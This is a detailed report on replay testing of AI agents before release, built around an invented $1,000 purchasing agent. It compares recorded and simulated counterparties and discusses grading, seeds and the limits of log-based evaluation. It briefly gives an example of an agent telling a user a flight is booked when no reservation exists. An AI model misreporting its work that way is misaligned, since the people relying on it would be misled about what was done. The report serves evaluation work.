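# Replay testing of AI agents before release: recorded and simulated counterparties, random seeds, and what the scores can show

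## What replay testing is and what it is used for

Replay testing is a way to check an AI agent before release. The developer runs the agent on recorded interactions, or against programs that simulate the people and agents it will later deal with, and scores what it does. An AI agent here is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with instructions and a set of tools, such as a search function or an order form. It works through a task in many steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

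In this report, the agent under test is the whole system being considered for release: the model, its instructions and its tools. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats testing "an agent" as testing the model together with the software around it. Strictly, then, changing one line of the instructions creates a new agent to test. A counterparty is any person or AI agent that the agent under test deals with. A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls, tool results and data changes in one interaction. A scenario is one test case, made up of a task, a starting state, a counterparty with its own goals, and a rule for success. The grader is the rule, program or model that decides whether a run succeeded.

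A program that needs random numbers usually computes a sequence that only looks random, and the random seed is the number that starts the sequence. The same program with the same seed produces the same sequence. If a simulated seller's lowest acceptable price varies from run to run, the developer can reproduce any particular price by reusing its seed. Reusing the seed may not reproduce the language model's output, though. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, point out that model output is not exactly reproducible even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next word.

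### A purchasing agent with $1,000 to spend

The running example is a purchasing agent. A company lets it spend up to $1,000 per order, and it searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with sellers' agents and places orders without asking anyone. The example is invented but close to current practice. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported that Amazon's marketplace for business software now lets companies give agents a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person. One executive Shao interviewed expects agents to take over small, high-volume purchases entirely, while humans stay involved in deals of seven figures and up. Walmart uses a negotiation agent from the firm Pactum to deal with suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), although that claim comes from Pactum's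 own website.

The middle column of this trace lists what a developer could record or simulate to rerun the same task with a new version of the agent.

| Step and event | Where it could come from in a test | What a grader could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The office manager requests 20 headsets for at most $1,000, delivery included. | A recorded request, or one that the developer writes | Nothing yet: this sets the task |
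| 2. The agent searches the catalogue, which returns Seller A at $52 each and Seller B at $49 each, before delivery. | The new agent's own search, run on a saved copy of the catalogue | Whether the search fits the request |
| 3. The agent requests a full price from Seller B's agent and receives a quote of $980 plus $35 for delivery. | A recorded reply or a simulated seller | Whether the agent treats the offer as $1,015, and so over the limit |
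| 4. The agent requests a bulk discount from Seller A's agent and receives an offer of $47 each plus $45 for delivery. | A recorded reply or a simulated seller | Whether the agent gave away its $1,000 limit while bargaining |
| 5. The agent accepts and calls the order tool, and the order database gains an entry for $985. | A test copy of the order system | Whether the entry exists, with the right item, quantity and total |
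| 6. The agent reports to the manager that the order went through at $985. | The new agent's own message | Whether the report matches the database |

Steps 5 and 6 check different things. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome with the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say at the end of a conversation that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. For the purchasing agent, the database shows whether the order exists and what it cost, but only the messages show whether the agent revealed its budget in step 4.

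A check on the final total would also pass an agent that takes the first affordable offer without looking further. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which buyers' and sellers' agents search, exchange messages, send order proposals and pay. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal, which made a fast response worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as a better offer. A developer who cares about price therefore has to score how the agent compares offers, as well as whether it stays within the limit.

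Replay testing lets developers find the purchasing agent's mistakes before release. A week of live use would also produce plenty of real traces, but each mistake would be a real order that somebody has to pay for or cancel. Older online services had a milder version of this problem. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) gives three reasons for avoiding live trials of a news recommender: the engineering is expensive, a bad algorithm annoys real readers, and live measurements drift so much over time that nobody can repeat a comparison exactly. According to Anthropic, developers without tests wait for complaints, reproduce each fault by hand, fix it and hope that they have broken nothing else.

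Recorded traffic is useful because it comes from real people, whose requests can be odd or lack details. A new product has no such traffic. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes how a language model can instead generate scenarios from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. Each scenario consists of an opening message and a hidden plan that sets out the simulated user's goals and reactions. A second step then plays out the conversation. Because the scenarios are based on the agent's instructions, they will tend to miss situations that the instructions don't cover.

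### Three uses that need different evidence

Developers use replay tests to catch regressions, compare candidate agents and predict live failure rates. Evidence that is good enough for one purpose can be nearly worthless for another.

A regression is something that used to work and stops working after a change. Suppose the live purchasing agent once bought from Seller B because it compared the $980 with its limit and left out the delivery charge. The developer adds a check to the order tool that rejects any total above $1,000. To test the check without a new negotiation, the developer can replay everything up to the order from the recording, then run the new tool on the old order.

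Chawla and Koul built Chronicle for this job and tried it on six recorded incidents. In one, a tool treated a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when the request was for about $1,000. Their test took the model's first response from the record and ran the tool live. The test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless rewording. The other five incidents gave the same results. When they instead took every step from the record, including the tool's result, the test also failed on the repaired code, because that code never ran.

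The six-out-of-six result is less impressive than it sounds, because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together and used scripted stand-ins in place of the language model. In a more informative experiment, they planted 192 small alterations in the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, including every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through. No test made from those recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because either the recorded input never reached the altered code or the altered check still made the same decision on it. The remaining 31 changed only details, such as a status label, that the tests deliberately ignored. The tests cover only recorded inputs, so a recording of a $1,015 order can't show whether the new check also works on an order in euros.

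A regression test needs a definite case with a definite verdict, however common or rare the case is in live use. Anthropic recommends that a regression suite pass at nearly 100%, so that any drop signals a fault, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a great start. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) fits such tests into ordinary software practice, with recorded traces, fixed stand-ins for the model's responses and automatic checks. Someone still has to be responsible for the verdicts. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which proposes a release workflow but hasn't evaluated it, warns against automatically replacing the expected behaviour with whatever the latest version did. After such a replacement, nobody can tell a regression from an approved change.

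A pass/fail result is not enough to compare two candidates, because both may stay under $1,000 while one bargains better. The obvious approach is to give both the same material. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which a new model receives the recorded tool results of an old investigation. The developer then compares its observations, inferences and final verdict with the original ones, over a batch of, say, 50 investigations. This measures agreement, but a better agent should disagree where the old one was wrong, so somebody still has to establish which verdict was right.

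A single pair of results can be misleading. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in four parallel runs of one market, two of which mixed a stronger model with a weaker one. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model acted for the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, the stronger model's advantage as a seller averaged $2.68, about a tenth of the $27 gap for the bike. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have missed the difference.

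The mix of scenarios can also reverse a ranking. Suppose candidate X completes 95% of plain orders and 60% of negotiated ones, while candidate Y completes 90% and 80%. If 90% of the test orders are plain, X completes 91.5% overall and Y completes 89%. If only half are plain, Y leads with 85% to X's 77.5%. Testing both candidates under identical conditions makes the comparison fair, but the ranking holds only for the mix of scenarios tested.

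Forecasting how often failures will occur in live use demands the most from a replay test. The scenarios must occur in roughly the same proportions as in live traffic, the counterparties must behave roughly as live ones do, and there must be enough runs for rare failures to appear. If the purchasing agent overspends once in 1,000 orders, a representative set of 50 will contain no overspending about 95% of the time. A suite of past incidents over-represents trouble by design, so its failure rate doesn't estimate the live rate, and a perfect score on it means only that the old faults are gone. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) attempts a forecast by having a candidate model answer recent conversations in place of its predecessor.

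### Replaying traffic to measure server speed

Engineers who run the servers behind agents use "trace replay" to mean a test of server performance. NVIDIA's *Agent Trace Replay*, part of the documentation for its model-serving software Dynamo, describes a recording of when each request to the model arrived, how long the input and output were, which parts of the input repeated earlier ones, and which requests belonged to the same session. By default, the recording leaves out the prompts, responses and tool arguments. The replay sends synthetic text of matching length on the same schedule, and engineers measure delay, throughput and the reuse of stored computation. The replay does not repeat the model's decisions or run any tools.

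For the purchasing agent, such a replay would help the company estimate how long the office manager waits on a busy morning and how many processors to rent. It could not distinguish the $985 order from the $1,015 one. NVIDIA acknowledges this limit and advises capturing a new live run whenever a changed response would lead the agent to use a different tool.

### Where the method comes from

Agent replay borrows from software debugging, the evaluation of recommendation systems and research on dialogue. Replay is most exact in debugging. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Processors are mostly deterministic, so rr records only what enters a program from outside, chiefly the results of its requests to the operating system and the timing of interruptions. When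 rr runs the program again on those inputs, almost every value in memory matches the first run. A developer can investigate a fault that appeared once in a hundred runs by replaying that run as often as necessary. Debugging aims to make the same program repeat its behavior, whereas a release test puts a changed agent into the old situation.

Evaluation from logs comes closer to that aim. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) outlined a method that Li and colleagues then developed at Yahoo under the name "replay".

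The log has to come from a period when the site picked articles at random. The evaluator runs the new algorithm on each logged visit. If the algorithm picks the article that the site displayed, the evaluator keeps the visit and includes the reader's click or non-click in the score. Otherwise the evaluator discards the visit. With K articles to choose from, each visit is kept with probability 1/K, so getting T usable visits requires about K × T logged ones. For example, a sample of 10,000 with 20 articles requires about 200,000 logged visits. If visits are independent, the kept ones have the same distribution as live traffic, and the estimate has none of the bias that a simulator introduces.

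A negotiation meets neither condition. Companies don't have their purchasing agents bargain at random to produce a clean log, and a seller's reply depends on everything the buyer wrote before it. Even with only ten possible moves at each of five turns, a random log would match a new agent's choices at every turn only once in 100,000 times, and free text allows far more than ten moves.

Dialogue researchers test systems with simulated users. A simulated user is a program that has a goal, such as booking a table for four, and responds to whatever the system under test produces, so researchers don't have to recruit a person for every conversation. Language models have made simulated users much easier to build. In τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents that Anthropic cites, one model plays the customer while the agent handles retail and airline cases.

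## Choosing between recorded and responsive counterparties

A developer testing a new version of the purchasing agent on last month's negotiations can reuse the sellers' recorded replies or have a program write new replies to whatever the agent sends. The usual designs are prefix replay, frozen replay and responsive simulation, which keep different amounts of the old conversation.

In prefix replay, the developer cuts the trace at a chosen point, gives the new agent everything before the cut, and scores its next response. For the headset order, the cut could come right after Seller B's quote of $980 plus $35 for delivery, and the grader would check whether the new agent treats the offer as $1,015. The history is exactly what happened, including the old agent's messages, and the test ends before anyone has to reply to the new agent. A ten-turn trace can supply ten such tests.

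Frozen replay runs the whole conversation. After each message the new buyer agent writes, it receives the seller's next recorded reply. The resulting conversation never took place, and the seller's messages may not answer the buyer's.

A responsive simulation has a fixed scenario but no script. The developer sets the seller's stock, goals and lowest acceptable price, and a program or model writes each reply to the agent's latest message.

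| Design | What stays fixed | What one test costs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix replay | The whole history up to the cut | One response from the agent | What does the agent do next in this exact situation? |
| Frozen replay | The counterparty's messages and their order | One response from the agent per recorded turn | How does the agent handle this sequence of messages? |
| Responsive simulation | The task, the starting state and the counterparty's goals | The agent's responses and the counterparty's replies, plus the work of building and checking the counterparty | How does the whole interaction turn out? |

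*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests chat models with a simulated user who reveals needs and constraints over several turns. The average conversation had 9.1 turns and took about 9 calls to the model under test and 17 to the model behind the simulated user. For the same case, frozen replay would need only the 9 calls and prefix replay only one. Running 490 scenarios on 12 models cost about $300, or roughly five cents a conversation, although two of the models ran locally at no charge and the figure excludes grading and scenario writing. Computing costs are therefore a weak reason to prefer recordings for short chats like these, and checking whether the simulated counterparty behaves like a real one is likely to cost far more.

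### Why a recording stops fitting

In the headset trace, Seller A quoted $47 in reply to the old agent's request for a bulk discount. If the new agent instead opens by offering $50 each, frozen replay still returns $47. The seller then appears to ask for less than the buyer offered, and the new agent gets credit for saving $60 that a real seller would probably have kept.

Suppose the new agent reveals its $1,000 limit to the seller. A live seller could respond by asking for $998. The recorded seller still asks for $985, so the mistake does not raise the price in the test. Recordings can also reveal information the new agent did not ask for. If the old agent asked whether a price included delivery, the seller's next recorded message mentions the delivery charge, and the new agent learns about it even if it would never have asked.

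These errors make the new agent look better than it is, but others make it look worse. A better negotiator might ask whether 25 headsets would qualify for a lower unit price, and the recording contains no reply to that question. The agent then receives a reply to some other question, and may repeat itself or give up on a good idea.

A recording becomes less likely to fit the new agent's behavior with each turn. For a rough estimate, suppose the new agent's action is equivalent to the old one's on 90% of turns, and that turns are independent. The recording would then still fit in about 35% of cases after ten turns (0.9^10) and about 12% after 20. To keep 90% of ten-turn recordings usable, the two agents would have to match on about 99% of turns.

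Real turns aren't independent. Suppose the two agents always match in half the conversations, which are routine, and match on 80% of turns in the other half. The average is still 90%, but about 55% of the recordings remain usable after ten turns, compared with about 35% if turns were independent. About nine in ten of those usable recordings are routine conversations, where the agents behave the same way and comparing them reveals no difference.

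Two messages can be worded differently and still be equivalent. A seller's agent would presumably give the same quote to "What's your best price for 20?" and "Is there a discount on 20?" Somebody therefore has to judge when a recorded reply no longer fits the new message, because a plain text comparison will flag too many replies that still fit.

### Reweighting the old logs

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating how a new decision rule would perform, using data from an old one. It leaves the recordings unchanged but gives some more weight than others.

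Suppose that after receiving a list price, the old agent asked for a discount half the time, and the new agent would ask 85% of the time. Each log in which the old agent asked gets a weight of 0.85/0.5 = 1.7, and each log in which it didn't gets 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The weighted average of the outcomes then estimates how the new agent would do. This doesn't require a model of the seller, because a seller that sees the same history has the same response probabilities with either agent, so they cancel out of the ratio.

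Yahoo's replay method is a special case in which the article is picked at random from K articles, so the ratio is K for a match and zero otherwise.

A negotiation has many turns, and the weight of a whole conversation is the product of the ratios at every turn:

w = [p_new(a₁) / p_old(a₁)] × [p_new(a₂) / p_old(a₂)] × … × [p_new(a_T) / p_old(a_T)]

Here a₁ to a_T are the old agent's recorded actions, and each probability depends on the conversation up to that point. Multiplying many ratios gives a few logs very large weights and most logs almost none. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of logs divided by the average of w². In the discount example, the average squared ratio for one turn is 0.5 × 1.7² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 1.49, or about 1.5. If every turn is like that and the turns are independent, the average of w² after T turns is 1.5^T. The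 effective sample size of 100,000 logs is then about 13,000 after five turns, about 1,700 after ten, and about 30 after 20.

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of an estimate made by reweighting logged rewards can grow in proportion to 2^H, where H is the number of steps. The proof covers a version that weights each reward only by the ratios up to the moment it arrives. The paper also shows that a popular variant with lower variance can need a number of logs that grows exponentially with H. Researchers call this problem "the curse of horizon".

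They have proposed several remedies, which help less here than elsewhere:

- Weighting each reward by the ratios so far seems as if it should reduce the noise, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that it doesn't always do so. In a negotiation the reward is mostly the final price, which comes at the end and so needs the full product anyway.
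- Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate how often the new rule would reach each state instead of weighting whole paths. That works when many logs pass through the same states, and free-text conversations almost never repeat.
- *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) leaves "negligible states" out of the product. For the purchasing agent this could remove greetings and thanks, but the bargaining would stay in.

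Importance sampling works only if the old agent had a real chance of doing whatever the new one does. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) points out that language-model agents act in free text, so the old agent gives almost no probability to most of what the new one would write. If the new agent always requests a written quote and the old one never did, the recordings contain no negotiations that weighting could use to estimate the new agent's results.

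The figure of 1.5 per turn also looks optimistic when the ratio compares the exact wording of whole messages. A developer could make the ratios manageable by grouping messages into moves, such as "asks for a discount" and "accepts", but someone would have to define the moves and estimate how often each agent makes them. That may be worth doing for a choice at a single turn, but I would not expect it to make the ratios usable over a 20-turn negotiation.

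### Frozen users compared with responsive ones

Chen and colleagues ran 200 matched cases under four conditions. When a model received a ready-made history and had to write only the final answer, the pass rate was 32.5%. With frozen user messages it was 35.0%, and with a responsive simulated user it was 36.5%. The pass rate was highest, at 43.5%, under fixed disclosure, where templates stated the scenario's facts turn by turn regardless of the model's replies.

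The gap between frozen and responsive users is three cases out of 200, which is too small to mean much. Fixed disclosure passed 14 more cases than the responsive user. Chen and colleagues say its templates make the task easier because they never omit or blur a fact, so they don't regard the extra passes as a sign of better simulation. In another experiment that fits this explanation, they took 320 combinations of model and scenario that consistently failed in conversation and gave the model all the user's facts and the final request in a single prompt. Half then passed.

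Chen and colleagues' next test suggests that frozen replay is a poor substitute for a responsive user, even though the averages alone might suggest otherwise. They chose pairs of models that had received opposite verdicts on the same scenario, each in its own responsive conversation. They then gave one model, the target, a frozen replay of the user's messages from the other model's conversation. Of the targets that had originally failed, 45.8% now passed, and of those that had originally passed, 54.2% now failed. In controls where models reused their own trajectories, only 3.6% of verdicts changed.

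Giving the target the source's entire conversation, including the source's replies, changed even more verdicts. The rates were 62.5% in one direction and 60.4% in the other, compared with none in the controls. This is prefix replay with another model's history. The effect is probably larger because the target inherits whatever the source has already agreed to.

These percentages are not general error rates for replay. Chen and colleagues selected only pairs in which the two models had opposite verdicts, so any changed verdict necessarily matched the source's. They did not measure how often a verdict changes when the two models agree. The selection also favours borderline cases. A model that passes a scenario half the time will often get the opposite verdict from the other model by chance, and any rerun could reverse its result.

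The low rate in the controls suggests that luck isn't the main explanation, but the controls seem to reuse the user messages that led to the original verdict. A second responsive conversation with the same model would have produced new messages, and perhaps more reversals. Chen and colleagues also don't give the number of pairs. All four percentages are consistent with 48 pairs in each direction, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

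Even with these reservations, the direction of the effect matters for release tests because the recordings normally come from the old agent. Suppose that with responsive counterparties, the new agent passes and the old one fails in 15% of scenarios, and the reverse happens in 5%, so the new agent is 10 points better. If the old agent's recordings changed verdicts at the rates in this experiment, and had no effect where the agents agree, the new agent would lose about 8 points and gain about 2. Its measured lead would shrink to roughly 4 points. A frozen replay can therefore hide much of a real improvement and, by the same arithmetic, much of a real decline.

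### Coding agents that switch model partway

Gonuguntla measured how far a run diverges from its recording when a different model takes over. Some services save money by switching between a cheap model and an expensive one during a task. Developers often evaluate these switches from logs, as though the rest of the run would have gone the same way.

The experiment used two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on real bugs in open-source software. One model worked on a bug until the model stopped. Gonuguntla then returned to points 30% and 70% of the way through the run, rebuilt the computer's state by re-executing every recorded command, and let the other model continue from there. The original model also continued from each point in a separate copy, as a matched control to measure how much a run changes without a switch.

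After an early switch, the first action differed from the recorded one in 74% of cases when the larger model took over and 77% when the smaller one did. In the controls, the figures were 35% and 6%. An evaluator working from the log would have scored 92–97% of the later decisions against states that never occurred. With late switches, that share was lower but still above 60%.

That measure is strict because it compares exact commands and counts everything after the first difference as invalid. Listing a folder's files with one extra option would end the match, so some of the "wrong" states were probably close to the right ones. When the smaller model continued its own run from the early point, 73% of later decisions failed the same test, so the switch to the larger model explains only part of the 97% failure rate. The switch in the other direction is better evidence, since 92% of later decisions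 failed, compared with 26% in its controls.

Gonuguntla also tried predicting the result of each switch from the second model's logged attempt at the same bug. The predictions matched the actual results 97–100% of the time, but this shows little because nearly every run failed. A success occurred or was predicted in five cases, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

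Five cases are too few to establish an error rate, and Gonuguntla claims only the direction of the effect. The experiment shows convincingly that the recorded states stop applying. But the models solved only 0–3% of the bugs, in batches of 30, so it doesn't show that log-based tests would rank competent agents wrongly.

A test can replay the start of a recorded run and then let the agent continue live, so that the agent starts in a real situation and its actions have real consequences. This is easy with a coding agent because the computer can respond to any new command. A purchasing agent would need a simulated seller to take over when the recording stops, because the original seller is no longer available to answer.

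### The same dispute in robotics and driving

Roboticists call a test open-loop, or offline, when the machine's decisions don't affect what it sees next, and closed-loop when they do. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) found that the difference can be large for household robots that fetch and put away objects without being asked.

The offline test replays a record of a resident's day and checks whether the robot's moves match what the resident did. Two earlier methods had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677 on this test. F1 combines the share of the robot's moves that were right with the share of needed moves that it made, and a perfect score is 1. Patel and Chernova then put both methods into a simulated home where the moves took effect and a language model played the resident, who could accept a move, undo it or put the object somewhere else. The scores fell to 0.216 and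 0.002. Undoing the second method's moves took more actions than the method saved, and the difference was 160% of the resident's normal total.

They attribute the collapse to offline replay's assumptions that the robot will keep meeting the same kinds of situations as in its data and that the person's goals won't change. If the robot leaves a cereal bowl in the wrong cupboard, the first assumption immediately fails. The resident has to move the bowl, which creates a pattern of movements absent from the robot's data and makes the robot more likely to err again.

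Patel and Chernova also tried a scripted resident, who follows the recorded routine and corrects misplaced objects but doesn't otherwise respond to the robot. The scores were still only 0.264 and 0.296, so for the first method, most of the drop came from the robot having to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes rather than from people adapting. The purchasing agent has the same problem whenever an early message commits it to something, even if the seller is a simple program with fixed prices.

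The closed-loop scale is harder, since even an oracle that knew the resident's future moves reached only 0.617 with the language-model resident and 0.651 with the scripted one. That may explain some of the fall, but it can't explain a score of 0.002. No real residents took part, and Patel and Chernova were also presenting a competing method, which scored 0.388 and 0.452 with the same two simulated residents.

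Engineers of self-driving cars have argued about the same question for years. In the simplest open-loop test, the software plans a path through a recorded scene and is scored on how far that path is from the one the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this distance with closed-loop scores from a driving simulator for seven planning systems. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where a useful error measure would come close to −1. (Recomputing the correlation from the seven pairs of figures in the paper gives about −0.14.) The paper also notes that the best open-loop entry in a 2023 competition drove poorly in closed loop.

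The main problem may be how replay tests are scored rather than their use of recordings. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, also replays recorded traffic that doesn't react, but it scores a planned four-second path on whether it would hit something, leave the road or fail to make progress, rather than on whether it resembles the human driver's path. For eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the simulator score. Eight systems is a small sample, the data come from published tables, and the simulator score doesn't measure performance on real roads. But the contrast suggests that a grader checking whether the purchasing agent's message accepts an offer above $1,000 should be more useful than one measuring how closely the message resembles the old agent's.

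Rankings based on the better score are still sometimes wrong. A very cautious planner ranked third of eight on the recordings but fifth in the simulator, which penalises driving too slowly. For similar reasons, a purchasing agent that asks for confirmation before every step could do well on recorded prefixes but frustrate a live seller.

Wang and colleagues also cite a finding from the self-driving company Waymo that open-loop error correlates with closed-loop failure rates within one family of models but not across different designs. None of these studies tested whether this holds for agents. If it does, recordings should be more reliable after a small edit to the agent's instructions than after a change of model.

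### What recordings do better

Recordings can contain behavior that a simulator's designer might not think to include. A real seller may quote per carton of six, attach an expired price list or answer only half the question. A simulated seller produces what its model and instructions make likely. It can also depart from its scenario, and Chen and colleagues found that a free-form simulated user may disclose facts at the wrong time.

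Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose recorded traffic for *DriveE2E*. They rebuilt 15 real road junctions in a simulator and took 800 traffic scenes from over 100 hours of roadside video. The car under test drives freely, and its view changes as it moves, but every other road user follows its recorded track. Yu and colleagues argue that programs for simulating reactive drivers are still immature and can behave unstably at crowded junctions. Making every road user reactive would also have made large tests impractical.

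Their compromise can produce collisions that a real driver might have avoided by braking. In one of the failures they describe, the test car accelerated too slowly and the recorded vehicle behind, which couldn't react, ran into it. The recorded seller has the same defect, which can produce false failures as easily as false passes.

Yu and colleagues also defend simple open-loop tests, within limits. A system that looked only at the car's own past motion had scored well on an older collection of mostly straightforward driving. On their junction recordings, the same type of system missed the recorded path by 8.36 metres on average, while the better planners missed it by about one metre. Varied and difficult recordings can therefore at least expose a bad system. They were less useful for picking the best one. The planner with the smallest error, 0.89 metres, completed 35% of the closed-loop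 scenes, while another with an error of 1.08 metres completed 47%.

The other major advantage of recorded counterparties is exact repetition. If two candidates receive the same seller messages in the same order, a difference between their results can't come from a seller who happened to be generous in one run. Closed-loop tests are noisier, and Wang and colleagues list cost and high variance between runs among the drawbacks of such tests.

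### A rule for choosing

A recorded counterparty is usually the better choice as long as its next message would still make sense as a reply to what the new agent has just done, because the recording is real, inexpensive to run and repeatable. Once the next message would no longer make sense, the developer should stop scoring or switch to a responsive counterparty.

Prefix replay suits tests of a single decision. For example, checking whether the agent adds $35 to $980 takes only one response, so no seller has to react. Prefix replay is also used to forecast live failure rates, but its accuracy at that doesn't determine whether it can test one decision.

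Frozen replay suits counterparties whose messages don't depend on the agent, such as a feed of price changes or a manager who sends three corrections in a row. For negotiations, it is best used to find the turn where the new agent departs from the old one. A release decision shouldn't rest on a score for the whole conversation, particularly when the recordings come from the same old agent that the new one is being compared with.

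A test needs a simulated counterparty that responds to the agent when the result depends on several exchanges, as with the final price, whether a seller exploits a leaked budget, or whether the deal closes. Each run can start from a recorded opening, which keeps some of the oddity of live traffic, and then the simulated seller takes over.

For driving systems, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends at least one test on real logs and one in which other road users react, because each supports claims that the other can't. For the purchasing agent, it would be sensible to run hundreds of prefix tests after every change, and full negotiations against responsive sellers before a release or whenever the underlying model changes. If the two give different estimates of the price the agent will pay, the responsive runs deserve more weight,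 provided that the developer has checked the simulated sellers against real ones.

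## Rebuilding the tools and data around the agent

The purchasing agent also searches a catalogue and calls an order tool, and both depend on data that change. A month after the headset order, Seller B may have sold out and Seller A may charge $55, while the order database already contains the $985 purchase that the test should repeat. The developer has to restore whatever could affect the result before rerunning the request.

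### What to record

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, proposes a replay protocol for agents that review suspicious transactions and repair faulty financial data. The developer first lists everything the rerun will hold fixed. This table applies the list to the headset order and adds the clock.

| Item | In the headset order | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact release, and the temperature actually sent to it | A change of model passes for an effect of new instructions |
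| Instructions | The full prompt, including the $1,000 limit | Nobody knows which rule the agent broke |
| Tool definitions | The names, descriptions and inputs of the search and order tools | The agent calls a tool differently because its description changed |
| Tool calls and results | The search, both listings it returned, and any errors | The replay has nothing to return |
| Parser (the code that turns the model's text into an action) | The code that reads "order 20 from Seller A" | A parsing fault looks like a bad decision |
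| Clock | The date and time of each step | A quote that was valid that day appears to have expired |
| Database state | The catalogue, stock and past orders before step 1 | The order tool rejects the new order as a duplicate |
| Stopping rule | A limit of, say, 12 steps | One agent gets longer to bargain than another |

If a tool draws random numbers, the record also needs the state of its generator.

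Khatchadourian's own logs had several problems. They listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. When the parser found no valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on the list, and the logs don't distinguish those cases from real decisions. The logging program also replaced some tool results with empty lists, so Khatchadourian couldn't check whether the evidence supported the agents' answers.

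### Cut-point replay, step by step

Chronicle, the tool that Chawla and Koul built for regression tests, records a run at the points where a rerun could turn out differently. For the spending check that the developer added after the $1,015 order from Seller B, a test would go like this:

1. The developer marks the boundaries in the agent's program. A boundary is a point where the program calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next.
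2. During the original run, Chronicle saves the input and output each time the program crosses a boundary, along with details such as the model version. It numbers the crossings, so a third search has its own entry.
3. The developer chooses which crossings to run live. Here these are the order tool and the model's final report to the office manager.
4. Chronicle restarts the program. The search results, the sellers' quotes and the model's earlier decisions come from the record. The order tool runs its new code on the recorded $1,015 order.
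5. An automatic check confirms that the tool refused the order.

If the program makes a recorded call more or fewer times than before, the replay stops with an error. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that counting calls doesn't detect a change of order, so two searches made in reverse order could each receive the other's results. A call that the developer forgot to mark for recording runs live without any warning.

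A tool that reads a clock or a database can also make the test result misleading. Suppose the order tool rejects quotes more than seven days old. If the test were run a month later, the tool would reject the $1,015 order because the quote was too old, and the test would pass even if the spending check were missing.

Chawla and Koul's six recorded failures included the mistaken stock sale, a refund for the wrong amount, an invoice in the wrong currency and the deletion of a live file. When Chronicle served everything from the record, all 20 repetitions were identical. Because the model boundaries were simulated, this shows only that the playback works. Each agent also had just three steps, with no loops or retries. Recording adds only about 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per crossing.

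In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool with a real model. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems that do web tasks. Their tool compares the position and content of each request with the record and ends the replay at any mismatch. The same failure recurred 68.0% of the time when they reran a task from the beginning, and 80.8% of the time when they replayed the recorded steps before a chosen point and ran the rest live.

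About one failure in five therefore disappeared without a repair, even with the history fixed and the temperature at zero. If a developer changes the purchasing agent's instructions and the overspending doesn't recur in a single replay, the new instructions may not be the reason. Full reruns are even weaker evidence. The original failure was absent from 32% of them, but the best method based on full reruns solved only 6.9% of the tasks within three attempts, which suggests that most of the runs without the original failure failed in some other way.

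### Live reruns and controlled replays

Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the developer supplies a frozen environment or a fixed rule for answering calls. If the new purchasing agent gets the headsets for $940 in a live rerun, it may have bargained better, or prices may have fallen. A controlled replay uses the old listed prices, so a fall in prices can't explain the saving.

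A live rerun can reveal problems that a frozen copy hides, such as a catalogue service that now returns prices in a different format. But the score then also depends on which services work that day. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) rechecked a large public collection of online tools that researchers had been using to test agents, and found that only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

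Khatchadourian also examined how much an agent varies when it repeats a task. The records covered 2,957 runs on invented cases with simulated tools. In one set, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data errors three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For a negative trade price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one.

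The developer therefore has to decide what counts as the same behavior. In the headset example, two runs might end in the same purchase but differ in which tools the agent called, the sequence of calls, their inputs or their results. A grader that compares only the purchase would miss an extra message to the office manager, while one that requires identical steps would fail an agent for checking Seller A before Seller B.

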